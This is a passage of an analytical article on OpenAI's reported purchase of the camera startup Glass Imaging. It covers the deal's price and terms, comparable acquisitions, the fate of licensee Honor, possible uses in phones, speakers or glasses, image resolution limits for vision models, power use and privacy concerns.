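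The investors who put $20 million into the 2025 round would have received either $50 million or $60 million from the $300 million sale, assuming the whole price went to shareholders. They owned a fifth of the company, worth $60 million, if the round's $100 million valuation included their investment, and a sixth, worth $50 million, if it did not.

The purchase was small for OpenAI. io cost almost 22 times as much, although it had nothing on sale, while Glass Imaging had a working product in at least one phone. OpenAI also paid less per employee. The June study had seven authors from Glass Imaging, so the $300 million price was at most about $43 million per employee, compared with nearly $120 million for io. If Glass Imaging had 30 employees, the price was $10 million each.

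### What "valued at" can include

The reported price of an acquisition often combines several kinds of payment. Shareholders may get cash or shares in the buyer. Employees may get retention pay, money or stock they receive only if they stay for some years. The buyer may hold back part of the total in case of legal claims, or pay it only if the team meets agreed targets.

In a hypothetical deal, OpenAI offers $200 million to shareholders and $100 million to staff who stay for four years. An employee might call this a $300 million deal, and an investor a $200 million one. Under US accounting rules, the purchase price would be $200 million, because payments that people forfeit by leaving count as wages. The 2025 valuation also covered only the company's shares, so in this example their value would have doubled since then, not tripled.

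Payment in OpenAI shares would add uncertainty. io's former owners probably gained a lot on paper as OpenAI's valuation rose, but Glass Imaging's owners would have received their shares after most of that increase. Holders of private shares also usually can't sell them freely.

OpenAI's net cost could also be a little lower than the price, because a buyer normally gets the company's remaining cash, and Glass Imaging may not have spent all of its 2025 funding. Unlike with io, OpenAI presumably had to pay for the whole company, because Glass Imaging does not list OpenAI among the investors on its website.

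### What OpenAI paid for

Income from existing customers can account for only a small part of the price. Honor is the only known phone customer, and its licence fee is not public. If Honor paid $1 for each of five million phones, Glass Imaging would receive $5 million, and OpenAI would have paid 60 times that. Even if the fee were several times higher, the purchase would be expensive for a company that wanted the income.

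The trained networks are also worth little on their own, because those made for Honor would work poorly with the camera in an OpenAI device. OpenAI can reuse the laboratory, the training software and the lens simulator to make new ones. Patents may add some value, but much of GlassAI builds on published research, which limits how broad a patent on the general idea could be.

The team is therefore probably the largest part of the purchase. Part of it works outside California. הלפרין (2026) reports in *דיווח* that Glass Imaging has a development centre in Israel that does much of the company's research and algorithm work.

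The premium makes most sense as a payment for time and for people who have already solved the problem. Glass Imaging developed its anamorphic lens and GlassAI with $31.5 million from investors plus whatever it earned, so a well-funded rival could probably repeat the work for much less than $300 million. But the company took seven years to get from its founding to a phone on sale. If OpenAI had built its own team, it would have had little chance of catching up before its first device, due in 2027 at the earliest.

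People can leave, however. Google brought back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer through a $2.7 billion deal in 2024, but he left for OpenAI less than two years later, as וולמן reported in *2.7 מיליארד דולר לא הספיקו* (2026). Calcalist also reports that Meta lost a $1.5 billion recruit within a year. Attar left Apple within about four years of selling it LinX. Retention pay commonly lasts four years, so OpenAI may face the same problem around 2030.

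Attar seems to be staying for now. *היזם שנולד בעפולה ומכר סטארט־אפ ב־300 מיליון דולר ל־OpenAI* (גלעד, 2026), a profile in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that he will develop a camera for a future OpenAI device. A day earlier, *הסטארט-אפ של זיו עטר הישראלי נמכר ל-OpenAI במעל 300 מיליון ד'* (וייזברג, 2026), also in Globes, cited the Journal as reporting that the plans for the technology were unclear.

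### Earlier purchases of imaging companies

Four earlier deals give some idea of what device makers pay for camera technology. The prices come from press reports, and the buyers did not publish them.

| Startup | Buyer and year | Reported price | What it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeSense | Apple, 2013 | about $350 million | Depth sensors, used in Microsoft's first Kinect |
| LinX | Apple, 2015 | about $20 million | Camera arrays, no phone on sale |
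| Corephotonics | Samsung, 2019 | about $155 million | Zoom lens designs, patents, a licence deal with Oppo |
| Xnor.ai | Apple, 2020 | about $200 million | Neural networks for cheap, low-power devices |
| Glass Imaging | OpenAI, 2026 | more than $300 million | GlassAI, one known phone customer |

Apple's purchase of PrimeSense is the closest in price, but PrimeSense had a far larger business. Its sensors were in more than 20 million Kinects, the motion-sensing cameras for Microsoft's Xbox console. Apple also paid more in 2026 dollars, nearly $500 million. Compared with PrimeSense, Glass Imaging was expensive for a company with so few sales.

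Xnor.ai is a better match for Glass Imaging. It was a small team that fitted neural networks onto limited hardware. It had raised about $15 million, and Apple paid roughly 13 times that, a somewhat higher multiple than OpenAI paid for Glass Imaging. Corephotonics had raised about $50 million and sold for only three times that, although its patents were valuable enough to sue Apple over.

Attar's second company, Glass Imaging, sold for at least 15 times as much as his first, LinX, or more than ten times as much after inflation. GlassAI was further along than LinX's cameras had been. OpenAI also had far more money to spend on hardware in 2026 than a new entrant normally would, and companies were paying very large sums for AI specialists. These deals suggest that $300 million is a high price for an imaging startup but not an extraordinary one for an AI team.

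### Honor and other licensees

As of mid-September, it was not publicly known whether OpenAI would keep supplying Honor. Glass Imaging's website was still promoting the software, but this is weak evidence of OpenAI's plans, because removing the product would have revealed the purchase.

Owners of an Honor 600 are unlikely to notice any change soon, because GlassAI runs on the phone and doesn't depend on a server that OpenAI could switch off. Honor may still need help when it fixes bugs or updates the operating system. How much help it can demand depends on its contract.

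If Honor changes the lens or sensor in a new phone, it needs new measurements and a new network. A manufacturer with a permanent licence to the existing software could therefore still lose access to these updates, which it needs every year.

Device makers that buy a supplier often stop serving its other customers. After Apple bought LinX, LinX's camera arrays did not appear in rival phones. The OpenNI website closed in 2014, after Apple bought PrimeSense. It had been the main source of the free software that outside developers used with PrimeSense's sensors.

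A customer can lose a feature even on products it has already sold, as Wyze did in the Xnor.ai case. Wyze, an American maker of cheap home security cameras, used Xnor.ai's software to recognise people. The software ran on the camera itself, as GlassAI runs on a phone. Wyze's contract let Xnor.ai end the arrangement at any time, and Xnor.ai did so in late 2019, shortly before news of Apple's purchase. Wyze then had to remove the feature with a software update, and the cameras could no longer tell people from animals until it found a replacement.

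A startup's licensing business sometimes survives an acquisition. Sony bought the Belgian depth-camera company SoftKinetic in 2015 and continued to offer its technology to other manufacturers. But Sony earns much of its money by selling image sensors to phone makers, so it already wanted customers like SoftKinetic's. OpenAI's position is closer to Apple's, because it wants the technology for its own devices.

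OpenAI has less reason than Apple to cut Honor off immediately. It has no phone on sale, so Honor is not yet a direct competitor, and fulfilling an existing contract would cost little. New projects for outside customers are harder to justify, because they would occupy engineers whom OpenAI probably bought Glass Imaging to get, in return for fees that hardly matter to a business of its size.

Phone makers may also be reluctant to keep working with Glass Imaging. To train a network in time for a launch, the company needs the phone's camera module, or at least detailed measurements of it, before the phone is public. After the purchase, manufacturers would be giving that information to OpenAI, which may be planning its own phone. Strictly separating the licensing staff from OpenAI's device team could reduce the problem, but the separation would be hard to maintain in a small company whose value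 lies in a few specialists.

Honor should be able to manage without GlassAI. It has its own imaging software, and Visionary.ai offers a competing neural ISP. The drone and wearable makers that Glass Imaging also sought as customers generally have smaller imaging teams than a large phone company, so they would find GlassAI harder to replace.

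## What OpenAI could use the camera for, and events since September 2026

OpenAI appears to have said nothing publicly about its plans for Glass Imaging between the Journal's report and early December 2026. The little news about its devices came mostly from court and from Asian suppliers.

### Device news from September to December 2026

OpenAI is close to missing its target for showing a first device. Lehane told Axios that the target was the "second half of 2026". Horne (2026) also reported in July, in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, that OpenAI planned to unveil the speaker this year and release it in 2027. No unveiling appears to have taken place by 5 December.

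The price is also still uncertain. MacRumors (2026) gave a range of $200 to $300 in July, while Bloomberg reported more than $300 in October, in an article that Claims Journal reprinted as *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

At the 14 October hearing in Apple's trade-secrets case, Judge Edward Davila leaned towards Apple but called its request to inspect every device and repository holding its secrets a "huge ask", according to that article. Apple's lawyer then offered to limit the inspections to a small number of employees. Two weeks later Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026) reports that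 the trial will not start before that month, so the speaker could go on sale months before it begins.

OpenAI told the court in October that it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era". It also detailed its accusation against the former employee who returned to Apple, alleging that this person sent more than a hundred confidential files, including images of unreleased hardware, to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for the claims.

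On 19 November the Chinese news service Cailian Press reported that FIH Mobile, a Foxconn subsidiary, had won the order to assemble OpenAI's phone, which would launch in late 2027 or 2028. 王 (2026), in *OpenAI将进军手机市场 产品最快2027年有望上市*, attributes this to one person in the supply chain and adds that Foxconn had not replied to questions. Another Chinese outlet, Securities Times, also reported the order, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*.

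These reports make the phone more credible than it was in September, but they don't fit well with earlier ones. The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had named Luxshare as the only manufacturer, whereas Cailian Press lists it as a parts supplier. Kuo had also estimated that OpenAI could ship 30 million phones in 2027 and 2028 combined. If the phone arrives at the end of 2027 or later, OpenAI would have to ship nearly all of them in 2028, which is a lot for a company's first phone.

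### A phone that competes with the iPhone

The simplest explanation for the purchase is that OpenAI wants its phone to take good pictures. Glass Imaging built GlassAI for phones, and people who buy an expensive phone expect a camera about as good as an iPhone's. Aggarwal's slides show 15x zoom pictures from an iPhone 16 Pro Max with GlassAI beside those from the newer iPhone 17 Pro Max. Glass Imaging needs one or two weeks to measure a camera and train a network, so it has plenty of time if the phone is a year or more away.

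Kuo expects a custom MediaTek chip with two AI processing units, which would suit a demanding neural network for processing photos. But Keverenge reports that Kuo also expects the camera hardware to emphasise helping AI understand its surroundings. That goal is different from taking attractive photos, although one camera could serve both.

The price is harder to explain, because OpenAI could have licensed GlassAI, as Honor did. At the hypothetical fee of $1 per phone from the previous section, licences for all 30 million phones would cost $30 million, a tenth of what OpenAI reportedly paid. Owning the company would keep GlassAI from rivals and give OpenAI priority access to its engineers, but better phone photos alone probably don't justify the extra cost.

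### A small camera in a speaker or glasses

OpenAI may instead want a camera that gives its models images of a room. The evidence for the speaker's camera is stronger than the evidence for any detail of the phone's camera. Aggarwal's slides list wearables, augmented and virtual reality, and security cameras among Glass Imaging's target markets.

However, the speaker has little need for GlassAI. Phone cameras are poor because phones are thin, and a doughnut-shaped speaker has room for a larger lens and sensor. The speaker's reported tasks aren't very demanding either. From 3 m away, a typical wide phone lens covers a scene about 4.5 m across. In a 12.5-megapixel picture about 4,080 pixels wide, a face 150 mm wide spans 136 pixels. Many face recognition networks take images only 112 pixels wide, so an ordinary camera would be good enough. Software like GlassAI could still help in a dim living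 room, where noise is the main problem.

The purchase also probably came too late to influence the choice of lens, because the speaker's design was reportedly final by July.

Glasses are a much better match because their frames have even less room for a lens than a phone has, and the camera has to be light. But The Information reported only that OpenAI was considering them, and ChannelNews' *OpenAI Tipped To Launch AI Smart Speaker With Camera* suggests that mass production might not start until 2028.

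According to MacRumors, Kuo argues for putting the camera in a phone because he considers the smartphone the only device that captures a user's full state in real time, including location. This is convincing for location and messages but not for vision, because a phone spends most of the day in a pocket or face up on a table, with its main camera blocked.

### Designing the lens for the model

OpenAI could also use Glass Imaging's lens simulator to design a camera together with the software that reads its pictures. According to *OpenAI 买下iPhone 人像模式幕后功臣，要给AI 装上一双新眼睛* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), engineers will probably plan the lens, sensor, AI chip, memory and model of future AI devices together from the start, and may later do the same with microphones.

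The joint design that Glass Imaging already practises judges a lens by how closely the finished picture matches the true scene. OpenAI could judge it by the model's answer instead:

error = difference between M(N(S(h ∗ x) + n)) and the correct answer

As before, N is the network that turns the blurred, noisy RAW data into a picture of the scene x. M is a vision model that answers a question about that picture, such as what the expiry date on a milk carton is. The computer would adjust the lens and N so that M gives fewer wrong answers. The resulting camera might keep the edges of letters sharp but reproduce smooth colours less accurately, because colour rarely changes the answer.

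OpenAI is in an unusually good position to try this, since it would control everything from the lens to the model. But a device keeps the same lens for life, and OpenAI replaces its models every few months, so a lens tuned to one model may suit the next less well. Training through a very large model would also be slow, so engineers would probably use a small substitute for M. A safer goal would be a lens that preserves as much information as possible for any model, which is close to what Glass Imaging already does.

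There is little evidence that OpenAI intends any of this. The best is the Globes report that Attar will develop a camera for a future device, which suggests his work would go beyond adapting software to a camera someone else designed.

### Buying scarce engineers

The purchase makes most sense as a way to hire Glass Imaging's staff, who were probably the largest part of what OpenAI paid for. They have designed phone lenses, built a laboratory to measure them and fitted a neural ISP onto a phone's chip, and few other people have done all three.

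The dispute with Apple is another reason to buy Glass Imaging. Apple employs many of the world's best phone camera engineers, but hiring them directly has become risky for OpenAI, especially now that the judge is asking about its recruitment. Attar and Bishop learned much of their trade at Apple but left by 2019, so any Apple secrets they still know are old. OpenAI had known about Apple's concerns since February, probably before it agreed to the purchase.

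This explanation also needs the fewest assumptions about products. A camera team would be useful to OpenAI whether it makes a phone, glasses or only the speaker, and plans for any of these could change. But the explanation leaves open what the engineers will build first.

### Faithful detail for an AI agent

虎嗅网 gives a more specific reason why OpenAI might want this team. It argues that GlassAI suits AI agents because it aims to restore only what the sensor recorded. People usually take photos to look at them, so a pleasing picture is enough. But an agent may act on what it sees, so invented text or objects can lead to a wrong action.

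The concern is sound. A good-looking image of a label doesn't help if an assistant reads a dose of 3 mg as 8 mg. But GlassAI doesn't fully solve the problem, because it also relies on learned expectations when the signal is weak, as the example of the letters e and c showed.

Cleaning up a picture can even make things worse by hiding that a detail was unreadable. If the camera software turns a smudged digit into a crisp 8, the model has no basis for replying that the digit is illegible and that the user should hold the bottle closer.

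Information theory makes the same point more generally. If a program processes RAW data without any other source of information about the scene, the result can't contain more information about the scene than the RAW data did:

I(scene; finished picture) ≤ I(scene; RAW data)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In principle, a large vision model could therefore do at least as well from the RAW frames, and it contains far more information about words and objects than a network with 4.5 million parameters. But developers have trained vision models mostly on ordinary finished pictures, and sending ten RAW frames of 200 megapixels each would take about 2.5 gigabytes. Software like GlassAI is useful because it packs most of the information into a small picture that the model can use.

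A camera for agents might therefore need different software from a camera for people. In *Dirty Pixels*, Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2021) trained one network to process RAW data and classify the objects in it, and rewarded it only for correct classifications. It learned to keep fine detail but left more noise and artefacts, so people would probably have found its pictures ugly. In very dim light, it did substantially better than conventional processing followed by a classifier.

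Better-looking images don't consistently help large vision-language models either. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, degraded and restyled the images in standard tests. The models sometimes answered better when an image looked worse to people, and standard restoration software did not reliably help. GlassAI therefore may not automatically improve a model's answers. However, those tests mostly didn't involve text at the limit of what a lens can resolve, where GlassAI should help most.

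Unlike a photographer sorting old pictures, an agent can also take another picture or ask the user to move closer, which often works better than any restoration.

### How much detail reaches the model

Extra detail is useful only if it reaches the model, and vision models limit the size of the images they accept. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, its "high" setting accepted images of up to 2,048 pixels on the longer side and 2.56 million pixels in total. A new "original" setting accepted up to 6,000 pixels on the longer side and 10.24 million in total. A 200-megapixel frame is almost 20 times as large as the higher limit, though newer models may accept more.

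Suppose a user asks about a label 3 m away, printed in letters 5 mm high, and the lens covers a scene 4.5 m wide at that distance. A lower-case e has three horizontal strokes separated by two gaps, so one stroke and one gap together take up two fifths of its height. The picture needs at least two pixels for each stroke-and-gap pair, or the strokes merge.

| Picture | Width in pixels | Height of letter | Pixels per stroke and gap |
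|---|---|---|---|
| Full 200-megapixel frame | 16,320 | 18 | 7.3 |
| Binned 12.5-megapixel frame | 4,080 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| "Original" limit, 4:3 picture | about 3,700 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Picture 2,048 pixels wide | 2,048 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Only the full frame shows the letter clearly. The lens can resolve the detail. On a sensor with 0.56 µm pixels, this pattern has about 250 cycles per millimetre, and a perfect F/1.9 lens would keep roughly two thirds of its contrast. A real lens keeps less, so correcting its blur would help, but not if the device then shrinks the frame to 2,048 pixels.

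Shrinking the picture also hides the faults that GlassAI corrects. Each pixel in the smaller version averages about 64 sensor pixels, which makes shot noise one-eighth as large relative to the signal. A blurred spot five pixels wide shrinks to less than one pixel. In decent light, good conventional software would probably do almost as well as GlassAI on a whole scene at this size.

A sharper camera therefore helps a model read small text only if the device crops the picture before sending it. A crop 2,048 pixels wide from the full frame covers about 56 cm of the scene, enough for a label, and the letter stays 18 pixels high. The device could first send a small version of the whole scene, and the model would reply with the area to crop. The device would then run the neural ISP on that area of the stored RAW frame and send the result. Processing 2.56 million pixels would take about a twentieth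 of a second on a 100-TOPS chip at full speed, compared with 3.6 seconds for the whole frame.

OpenAI's models have been able to crop and enlarge pictures while working on an answer since o3 and o4-mini came out in April 2025. Enlarging a picture doesn't help if the camera has discarded the detail, so the device has to keep the full frame until the model has finished. A single RAW frame takes about 250 megabytes at ten bits per pixel.

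Research supports the cropping step. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that models answered less accurately when the subject of the question was small in the picture, and that cropping to the subject improved their answers. The models often focused on the right spot even when they answered incorrectly, so a model may well be able to identify where the device should crop before it can read the text.

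Many everyday tasks don't need any of this. If the user holds the same label 50 cm from the camera, the letter is nearly 14 pixels high even in the 2,048-pixel-wide picture. GlassAI helps most with distant text, such as a departure board, and in glasses whose wearer doesn't want to walk up to everything.

### Power, heat and data

A camera that is often on needs to use very little power, particularly in glasses. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a 154 mAh battery, which holds about 0.6 watt-hours. In December 2024, Meta introduced a mode that lets its assistant process continuous video, and it lasted about 30 minutes on a full charge. The glasses therefore used about 1.2 watts, most of which turned into heat next to the wearer's temple.

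GlassAI would add to this. Processing a 12.5-megapixel picture takes 11 trillion multiply-adds, or 22 trillion operations. If the chip can do 10 trillion operations per joule, a fairly generous assumption for a phone chip, each picture uses about 2.2 joules. Processing one picture a minute for 16 hours would alone use up the whole battery of those glasses. One picture a second would take 2.2 watts, and running the full photo network on 4K video would take about 45 watts.

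A phone has roughly 30 times the battery capacity of those glasses, so power is a problem for continuous full-quality processing but not for an occasional picture. A plugged-in speaker only has to get rid of heat, but it would have to save power whenever its owner carries it around.

Sending every picture to a server would also use a lot of computing power and data. OpenAI's models divide a picture into patches, typically 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture of 2.56 million pixels has 2,500 patches. At one picture a second, the model would process 9 million patches an hour for each user. At about two bits per pixel after compression, the device would upload 2.3 gigabytes an hour. A home internet connection could handle this, but the uploads would soon exhaust many mobile plans. A customer who pays $300 once for a speaker would also be very expensive to serve at that rate. ChannelNews mentions computing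 requirements as one reason for the reported delays.

The practical way to save power is to keep the camera mostly idle. A tiny network can process a small, coarse picture and wake the rest of the device when a person appears or the user asks a question. Phone chips have had such low-power camera modes for several years. The device would then use GlassAI on a few selected pictures, which suits GlassAI's strengths and the power available. But the tiny network has to detect the right moments, and a speaker that is supposed to act "proactively" can't wait for its owner to ask.

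### Privacy

A home camera exposes guests and children to risks that only its buyer can choose to accept. ChannelNews expects scrutiny from regulators and from consumers wary of always-on devices in the home. Horne's report that the speaker may combine cameras and other sensors with personal data makes such scrutiny more likely.

Face recognition raises the most difficult questions. Apple's Face ID checks the face of someone trying to unlock a phone, but a speaker that recognises its owner in a room has to check every face that appears, including other people's.

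In Illinois, a company needs written consent before it collects measurements of a person's face. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under that law over its photo-tagging feature. OpenAI may be able to avoid the problem by storing the measurements only on the device. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim against Apple over Face ID and similar features because the data stayed on users' own devices. But this might not reassure guests whose measurements are stored on their host's device.

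Sharper cameras extend the range of such systems. By the same arithmetic, a face spans 112 pixels at about 3.6 m in a 12.5-megapixel picture, and at about 14.6 m in a sharp 200-megapixel one, far enough to cover people across a street. The longer range matters much more for glasses and phones than for a speaker.

Meta's camera glasses have already raised these issues. In 2024 two Harvard students sent video from Ray-Ban Metas to a public face search engine and identified strangers, in some cases finding their home addresses. Meta replied that the glasses had no face recognition and that the students' software would work with pictures from any camera. Meta was right about the software, but glasses make it much easier to photograph strangers without them noticing. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition itself, though Meta said it was still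 considering its options.

Meta's glasses have a small light that turns on during recording. In 2021, Irish and Italian regulators questioned whether people would notice the light on an earlier model. Meta made it larger in 2023 and designed the camera not to record if someone covers the light. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling the light for about $60, so a determined user can still record without it.

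A recording light would be even less useful on a device that watches all day, because it would always be on and people would stop noticing it. The speaker could have one light for the low-power mode and another for when it saves or sends a picture. A physical shutter, like those on many of Amazon's speakers with screens, is easier to trust because anyone in the room can see that it is closed. But while the shutter is closed, the speaker can't be proactive about anything it needs to see.

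Another concern is who can see the pictures after they leave the device. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contractors in Kenya had reviewed intimate footage from Meta's glasses, including people undressing. Meta said that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its assistant, and that it filters the material to protect privacy. OpenAI would also be tempted to use such pictures, because footage of ordinary homes is valuable for training models meant to help people at home.

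OpenAI appears not to have explained how its devices will handle pictures. If it stored pictures from people's homes, a court could order it to hand them over, as one did with ChatGPT conversations. The New York Times demanded 20 million conversations in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In November 2025, OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy, and said that its long-term plans included encrypting messages so that only the user holds the key. The court still ordered it to hand over the conversations, with identifying details removed. Those details are much harder to remove from a picture of a living room than from text.

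Encryption of that kind would protect stored pictures, but a server normally has to decrypt a picture before a model can analyse it. Processing pictures on the device and deleting them soon afterwards would protect people better. Cropping helps as well, because a close-up of a medicine label reveals much less than a picture of the whole bedroom. A small model on the device would have to choose the crop, because the two-step method described above starts by sending the whole scene.
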